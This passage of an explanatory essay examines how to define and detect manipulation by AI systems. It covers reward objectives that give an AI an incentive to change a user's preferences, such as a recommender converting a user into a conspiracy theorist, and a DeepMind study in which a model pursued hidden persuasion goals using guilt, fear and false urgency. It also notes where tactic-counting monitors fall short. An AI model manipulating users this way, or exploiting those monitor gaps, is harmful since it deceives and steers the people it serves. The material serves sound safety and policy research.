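The inaction policy isn't always easy to identify. A news feed has to show something, so in their clickbait example the researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

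### Eight choices of judge

To train an AI in this model, a designer has to say whose scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a flaw in every one. In this table, Bob starts in his natural state:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each moment | Converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
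| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Converts him | It gives the AI a free hand to change the final judge |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | It can lock in his first views, or make him miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help him improve beyond that, and may still influence him badly |
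| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how his evaluations develop | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | It still rewards clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push him away from that version |
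| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

Initial reward matches the test of approval beforehand, final reward matches approval afterwards, and privileged reward covers approval on ideal reflection. Carroll and colleagues count path-specific objectives as close to natural shifts reward. They also compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. With final reward, the AI converts Bob even if it has only one step, because Bob would score it 100 after converting but only 10 if left alone.

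Under initial reward, an AI serves Bob's original wishes. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it will keep him one, and draw him back in if he happens to lose interest. This failure is less obvious because such an AI seems to have no reason to change his wishes. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI pushes someone away from the wishes it serves. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can encourage him, but once he is a poet he will hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant will make him a poet and keep him at it, although he will then score every step −10.

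### No influence, or only influence that everyone wants

Constrained real-time reward avoids influence by permitting only policies under which the person's evaluations develop exactly as they would have under inaction. Among these, it picks the one that pleases him most. In most of the researchers' examples, inaction is the only policy left.

If the driver's cognitive state includes her beliefs, the constraint forbids the bridge warning, because warning her changes that state and silence doesn't. An influence ban only takes away the assistant's reason to warn her, while the constraint would also stop an assistant that had some other reason, such as a separate reward for accurate messages.

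ParetoUD is the researchers' attempt to let good influence through. It starts from unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the person does at least as well as he would under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ

Here *π* is the AI's policy, π_noop is the inaction policy, and EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give in state *θ*. Among the policies that qualify, ParetoUD picks one the AI can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

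A policy of warning drivers about collapsed bridges could pass, since drivers would want such warnings both before and after hearing one. Telling a patient about the trial results could easily fail. A patient who thinks the drug is useless may prefer that his doctor say nothing rather than try to persuade him, and his veto is enough to block the persuasion, even if he would be grateful for it later.

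Carroll and colleagues' rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist, because it counts every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. If a tutor were persuasive enough to make a pupil despise arithmetic, the version of the pupil who despises it could veto a lesson on 7 × 8, even if the tutor never intended to cause that change. The rule therefore lets an AI do less to help a person as its ability to change that person's mind grows.

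Yet unambiguous desirability can also allow influence that looks bad. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. By frightening him about dehydration, the AI can make him aim for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD picks this policy. The original Charlie is pleased with the result. The frightened Charlie rates it −5, but he would rate drinking one unit no higher. No version of Charlie objects to the policy, but he ends up worried all the time, and the researchers list it as hard to assess.

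### Bob's twin

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, Diana scores doing nothing 10 and a nudge −100. When she is energised, she scores doing nothing −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

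The two problems have the same states, actions, effects and scores, and differ only in their names. Many people feel that the AI should leave Bob alone but that nudging Diana is at least defensible.

A criterion defined on the model takes those states, actions, effects and scores and returns the permitted policies. The same input always gives the same output, so the criterion permits the same policies for Bob and Diana. If the right answers for them differ, it is wrong about at least one. This holds for all eight objectives, any combination of them, and any future formula that uses only the model. It also holds for benefit and approval if the designer measures them by the person's own scores.

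The argument works only if the right answers in the two cases differ, and Carroll and colleagues don't insist that they do. They mark nudging Diana as hard to judge, since she may want to be left in peace. Someone who thinks the trainer should leave her alone can choose inaction in both cases, and the argument then fails. The trial results make that choice harder to accept. Suppose the sceptical patient scores his doctor's persuasion −100 and her silence 10, and that once convinced he scores them 100 and −100. His scores then match Bob's too, yet few people would tell the doctor to keep quiet.

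A defender of real-time reward could answer that the scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, natural Bob's score for it should be lower than −100, low enough to outweigh the pleasure he would get from it later. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Adding up the two Bobs' scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

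### Adding facts to the model

The researchers concede that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. A designer could add to the model whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana, such as whether the AI's statements were true, whether the person agreed to be influenced, and how the influence worked.

Carroll and colleagues mention the option of scoring every action as the person would score it if his beliefs were correct. This settles some cases. The patient would approve, since he objects only because he wrongly thinks the drug does nothing, and Bob would presumably not want videos full of falsehoods. It doesn't settle Diana's case, because she can hold the same correct beliefs about exercise when she is tired and when she is energised, and still feel differently about getting off the couch.

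Agreement separates Diana from Bob, because she installed a personal trainer and he never asked for conspiracies. It is less useful for judging a betting app. Suppose a man has agreed to receive the app's reminders. Each one is true ("your free $10 bet expires at midnight") and, like Diana's, arrives when he is tired and on the couch. He dislikes the reminders when he is calm, but wants more of them once he is betting. His case and Diana's can match exactly in truth, agreement, method and scores, yet most people would say the app exploits him.

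The obvious difference is that Diana benefits from exercise, while the man loses money. To capture this difference, the designer needs a measure of benefit that doesn't come from what either of them says they want, so the designer has to decide what is good for other people.

So a richer model can escape the argument, but only if its designer first chooses a standard for judging whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that the designer can then always turn that standard into an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state. If legitimacy depends on facts that somebody can record, some such problem captures it, but the theorem doesn't help the designer choose the standard.

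The researchers also suggest letting people score the change itself. Tired Diana might dislike a nudge but like the idea of something that gets her moving, while natural Bob would dislike both the videos and how they would change him. This would capture much of what people mean by autonomy. But Bob the believer would be glad he had changed, so the two versions of him would disagree about the change just as they do about the videos.

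Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. An AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises by imitating human judgments of good and bad influence. Byrnes doubts that this would keep working for the kind of AI he works on, because a system that talks to enough people for long enough can change the judgments it is supposed to follow.

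## Can manipulation be recognised by how it works on the mind?

A tutor who frightens a pupil into reciting his multiplication tables every night may leave him with accurate beliefs, better marks and, one day, gratitude. If she has still done something wrong, the fault is in her method. Under a criterion based on method, whether influence is acceptable depends only on how it changes the target's mind, regardless of what he ends up believing or how he feels about it. This criterion allows rational persuasion, which means giving him reasons and evidence that he can check, and rules out manipulative methods. To use it, a designer needs a way to tell which methods are manipulative.

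### What philosophers think manipulation is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving could charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Noggle uses these tactics to test the main definitions of manipulation.

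Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, although such messages probably don't work as well as people imagine. But Tonya can think about everything Irving does before she gives in, so none of his tactics would count as manipulation. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational, but this is too broad because it includes smart clothes at a job interview and graphic pictures of what happens to drivers who text. Philosophers can exclude these by treating fitting emotions as part of reason, but they then have to say which emotions are fitting, which is nearly the question they started with.

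Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit their targets' reasoning instead of bypassing it, and so interfere with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This describes the invented return well, since the client reasons soundly from a false figure and hands over his savings. Noggle objects that philosophers recognise several kinds of reason, and that accounts like Renzo's are hard to assess until someone picks one. The false trail shows why the choice matters. The gang has a reason to search in the south if we judge by its own aims, but not if we judge by ordinary morality, so the witness manipulates the gang on one reading but not on the other.

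Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. By this definition, a guilt trip is manipulation because it makes someone feel guiltier than he should, but a teenager who keeps asking for a phone isn't manipulating anyone, because he deceives nobody.

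The trickery account also needs a standard for which beliefs and emotions are faulty. If the standard is what the influencer believes, a sincere conspiracy theorist who converts his neighbour hasn't manipulated him, though he has if the standard is the facts. We can't use the influencer's beliefs to judge whether the conspiracy feed manipulates people, because an algorithm trained on clicks may have no beliefs about conspiracies.

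Pressure explains why nagging can be manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. He takes it to stay on good terms with her, without being convinced. They place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, because he could resist but would find it awkward. Pressure doesn't explain manipulation that works purely by deceit, though. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, and doesn't have to press him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

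Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call this the most influential view in their field. They treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it sometimes fails, because people often know when someone is guilt-tripping them.

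Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of Irving's tactics, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In a 2025 book, Cohen asks how closely an influence resembles operating a person like a machine. Exploiting a weakness, hiding the method and causing unwanted effects all increase the resemblance, but no single one is required. On this view, manipulation has no clear boundary, so a designer who needs one has to choose where to put it.

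### Choosing between two true statements

Citing trial results looks like rational persuasion, but the doctor still has to choose how to describe them. She can say that the drug prevents a third of strokes, or that it lowers her patient's risk over ten years from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100. Both statements can describe the same result, but the first sounds more impressive. Noggle mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

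Some people defend the doctor's choice of the more persuasive wording by saying that she has to use one or the other. Noggle compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man who uses the crowding to shove a rival out of the door, to make him late for a job interview, still wrongs him. The doctor can't excuse her choice by saying that she had to use some wording. She could give both figures, though she would have to put one first.

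### A manipulative method may still be justified

Philosophers have mostly avoided making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator, Irving, plays on her emotions to find out where it is. He manipulates her, but few people would think he should stop.

Noggle finds it plausible that there is only a presumption against manipulation, a view Marcia Baron has defended. The presumption doesn't apply to misdirection in games or to a play that works on its audience's feelings. In emergencies it applies, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. This gives the expected answers for the poker bluff, which belongs to a game, and the false trail, which saves a life. But with a rule of this kind, those answers come from its exceptions, which the designer still has to write, and knowing which methods are manipulative doesn't help with that.

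### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin and colleagues attribute to them a definition based on the first three, under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. But Carroll and colleagues' published paper doesn't settle on one definition.

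The paper argues that manipulation probably requires covertness. It counts an AI's influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and as coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. By this rule, a teenager who nags his parents coerces them, which seems too strong a word.

A system can manipulate people without having an incentive to, so a designer who looks for incentives in a causal influence diagram may miss some manipulation. A language model trained to imitate novels and internet posts may copy the guilt trips in them, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

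Intent is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton, one of the researchers, has proposed a more exact test in which a system intends a result if four things hold:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe when the result occurs.
- It foresees that its action will cause the result.
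- It benefits from the result.

The conspiracy feed meets two of the four conditions, since it could have shown other videos and it gains clicks. It could fail the other two, because it observes clicks rather than beliefs and, if it learned by trial and error, may contain no forecast of how its recommendations affect people. Even then, it could still lead its users to believe the conspiracy theories.

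Another test, similar to the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans propose for feeds, is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The conspiracy feed would stop creating believers if believers clicked less, which suggests that its steering is intentional. Running this test doesn't require looking inside the system, though it does require retraining it in an altered simulation. But an algorithm that orders arithmetic exercises to help pupils learn would also count as intentional under this test, because it would choose another order if pupils learned differently.

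Asking people whether they have noticed an influence can make it seem less covert than it is, because the question can put the idea into their heads. Suppose that 40 of a feed's 100 users have noticed that it is steering them, and that 30% of the others say yes when an interviewer suggests it. The survey then counts 58 aware users instead of 40. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, though even its designers may not fully understand it.

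Commenters on *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* discuss a mathematical version of covertness. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that the outside affects the inside only through them. Influence would be covert if it got past a person's blanket without her deliberating about it. One commenter thought this possible but wondered how much it adds. Somebody would have to define the blanket so that an argument goes through it and a covert message goes around it, although both arrive through her eyes and ears.

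Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that measuring harm brings back the disputes about baselines and about which beliefs are good for people.

### Is a bluff covert? Is a surprise party?

Poker players know that their opponents will try to influence them, and by what methods. In Kuhn poker, the player with the queen can calculate that one bet in four is a bluff, but she doesn't know whether this bet is one. So the bluff is covert if covertness means hiding what the influencer is doing on this occasion, but not if it means hiding the kind of method.

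The table applies both readings to the test cases, along with the trickery and pressure accounts.

| Test case | Trickery? | Pressure? | Is the kind of method hidden? | Is this use of it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge warning | No | No | No | No |
| Arithmetic lesson | No | No | No | Partly |
| Trial results | No | No | No | No |
| Poker bluff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False trail | Yes | No | No | Yes |
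| Surprise party | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Invented return | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Conspiracy feed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The poker bluff counts as pressure because a bet makes it costly to stay in the hand, but an honest bet does the same. The arithmetic lesson is partly hidden because the pupil doesn't know that his tutor asked about 6 × 9 to check whether he had swapped two answers.

Whether an influence is open or covert doesn't separate a surprise party from fraud. The guest of honour knows that friends throw surprise parties, and the client knows that some sellers lie. If that knowledge is enough to make an influence open, then a seller's invented investment return is as open as a bluff. If it isn't, the party is as covert as the fraud, and more so than most frauds, since the guest's friends would lie if she asked.

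Asking whose aim is hidden gives worse answers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product, and it fits the conspiracy feed. But a designer who looked only for hidden objectives would clear the seller, because the client knows that the seller wants a sale, and would flag the friends as manipulators, because the guest doesn't know that they want to surprise her.

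### Ten thousand conversations about money, health and politics

Google DeepMind tried counting manipulative tactics directly. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of its Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India).

Participants first recorded an opinion, such as whether they supported a policy or how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. The model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics with half of these people, while with the other half it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants then recorded their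 opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus.

The researchers measured method and result separately. For method, another language model read the public policy conversations and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
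- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

To measure the result, the researchers counted how many people changed their opinions or acted on them. They call this persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because an honest argument in the same conversation could have caused the change.

The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. The results differed much less:

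| Subject | Model compared with cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more opinions and got more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing opinions, with no other significant difference |
| Health | The goal-only version strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did | Reversed more opinions |

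Using over three times as many manipulative replies didn't reliably persuade more people. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. A model may also resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would produce the same link between guilt and failure to persuade.

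A monitor that counted the eight tactics would miss a lot. One-sided selection isn't on the list, yet every participant received one-sided information, including those who only read cards. The prosecutor who designs his investigation to win convictions uses none of the tactics, while the seller who invents a return probably uses one, a false promise.

The findings may not carry over to other people or subjects. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, perhaps because its safety training made it repetitive there or because the health cards were unusually convincing.

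The experiment depended on deception. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the non-profits behind the petitions, then told participants the truth and quizzed them to make sure they had understood. A ban on causing false beliefs would stop an AI from running such a study.

### Persuading people with facts

AI may persuade people mostly through facts rather than manipulative tactics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual information in the replies mattered most, ahead of the model's size and how far it tailored its messages to the person. They also cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. The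 evidence on tailoring is mixed, since another group found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the training and prompting that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This weakens the apparent support for a criterion that allows rational persuasion, because a message full of figures has the form of rational persuasion whether or not the figures are right. A person who hears thirty claims in ten minutes can't check them all, so a monitor that looked only for evidence and arguments would approve conversations in which the listener couldn't evaluate either.

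A monitor also cannot use persuasive power as a sign of manipulation. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2026) report in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that AI can out-persuade people who were promised rewards for succeeding. An AI might do that by lying skilfully or by knowing more. Limiting how persuasive it may be would restrict the well-informed doctor along with the fraudulent seller, a drawback that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned policymakers about.

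### How laws and developers draw the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a technique only if it meets a threshold of significant harm and is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines contrast this with lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to weigh it.

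An AI that sold the fund by inventing its return would probably break this rule if the client lost his savings. A poker program that bluffs for small stakes wouldn't, because its deceptive technique does little harm. The harm threshold settles many cases that the description of methods leaves open, but it may also allow some manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that a platform may keep a user scrolling when he wants to stop, so that he doesn't do his laundry that afternoon. The harm looks trivial each time, but the lost time may add up to years.

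The word "purposefully" is also a problem because it isn't obvious whose purpose counts. The same paper suggests that the designer's intention can count as the system's, or that the law could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as it does with negligence. The first option works poorly for the conspiracy feed, whose designers wanted clicks and may never have thought about conspiracies.

Franklin and colleagues commented on a 2023 draft of the Act, but two of their points still apply. The prohibition concerns behaviour, so it could miss a system that changes what someone wants now but affects his behaviour only much later. They also propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. If a regulator used this definition to decide which techniques are manipulative, the test would be circular.

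Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or sound arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. DeepMind's eight tactics do not include this kind of one-sided selection.

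Allowing accurate emotional appeals would permit the bridge warning, which ought to be frightening. The trial results are a harder case because the patient should feel some concern about a 6 in 100 risk of a stroke. A judge can't tell whether his doctor has frightened him too much without deciding how much fear that risk deserves.

Anthropic also gives Claude the rule of thumb that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The seller can't disclose that he made up the figure. The hosts of the surprise party can't disclose their plan on the way to the restaurant either, but they will an hour later, and a poker player may show her jack after the hand. To allow these cases, a designer would have to let the disclosure come afterwards, and the witness couldn't safely tell the gang for years.

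### Does manipulation have a precise definition at all?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews every approach he can think of to defining manipulation and guesses that it has no "True Name", or none that would help with aligning AI. He takes the term from the researcher John Wentworth and uses it to mean a definition with no gaps an AI could exploit, even as the AI's understanding of the world changes.

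Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. People imagine that a choice begins with the person who makes it. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, they trace the press back to Bob's will instead, and say that Bob manipulated him. But every choice has earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and what other people say. An AI that understood people well enough would see such causes behind an honest lesson as clearly as behind a con, so Byrnes expects the everyday idea to constrain its plans less and less.

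His diagnosis is more convincing for desires than for beliefs. The repaired sensitivity test compares how far a belief moves with how far the evidence justifies moving it, and it works even if every belief has a cause. There is no comparable test for desires, because no likelihood ratio determines how strongly Derek should want to be a poet after a conversation with his assistant.

Wentworth disagreed in the comments. He thinks a general intelligence probably solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself that can also solve problems. One part could often reach its own goal more easily by overwriting another part's goal so that both worked on the same thing. If the parts kept doing this, the whole system could never carry out a complicated plan. So he concludes that any working general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating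 each other. He guesses that there is one natural way to do this, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. He admits his argument doesn't show what it is.

Byrnes replied with the example of someone who is going out in ten minutes and wants to dry a wet sweater, but the only quick way is a hot dryer that would shrink it. The part of his mind planning how to dry the sweater doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice, because that wish stays active in the background. Wentworth answered that the likelier danger is one task taking over all of a person's attention, since people often get absorbed in a step and forget what it was for. Byrnes draws only the familiar lesson that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would bother the supervisor.

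Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not extend to conversations between an AI and a person. The parts of one mind share a goal, and one part has interfered with another if that goal suffers. A person talking to an AI has no fixed goal of that kind. Byrnes makes a similar point against a different proposal, in which an AI would learn what it is to be manipulated by protecting its own goals. An AI that wants paperclips wants to keep wanting them, whereas people are still finding out what they want and expect some conversations to change it.

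### Judging case by case

Without a definition, developers can fall back on people's judgements of particular cases, an approach Byrnes describes as giving up on a True Name. The law, though, may need only an approximate definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks it is enough for the definition to pick out the forms worth regulating.

DeepMind's count of manipulative tactics already relies on judged cases. Akbulut and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of each tactic, then compared its ratings of 499 replies with those of crowd workers and experts. Byrnes fears that an AI could gradually shift such judgements. A developer could prevent this by collecting them before releasing the AI and never updating them. But the collection would then contain only methods that people had already seen, so a judge relying on it would have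 no examples of any new way the AI found to change minds. Akbulut and colleagues faced a mild form of this limit. They had validated the model's ratings only on conversations about public policy, so they didn't use it to count tactics in the conversations about money and health.
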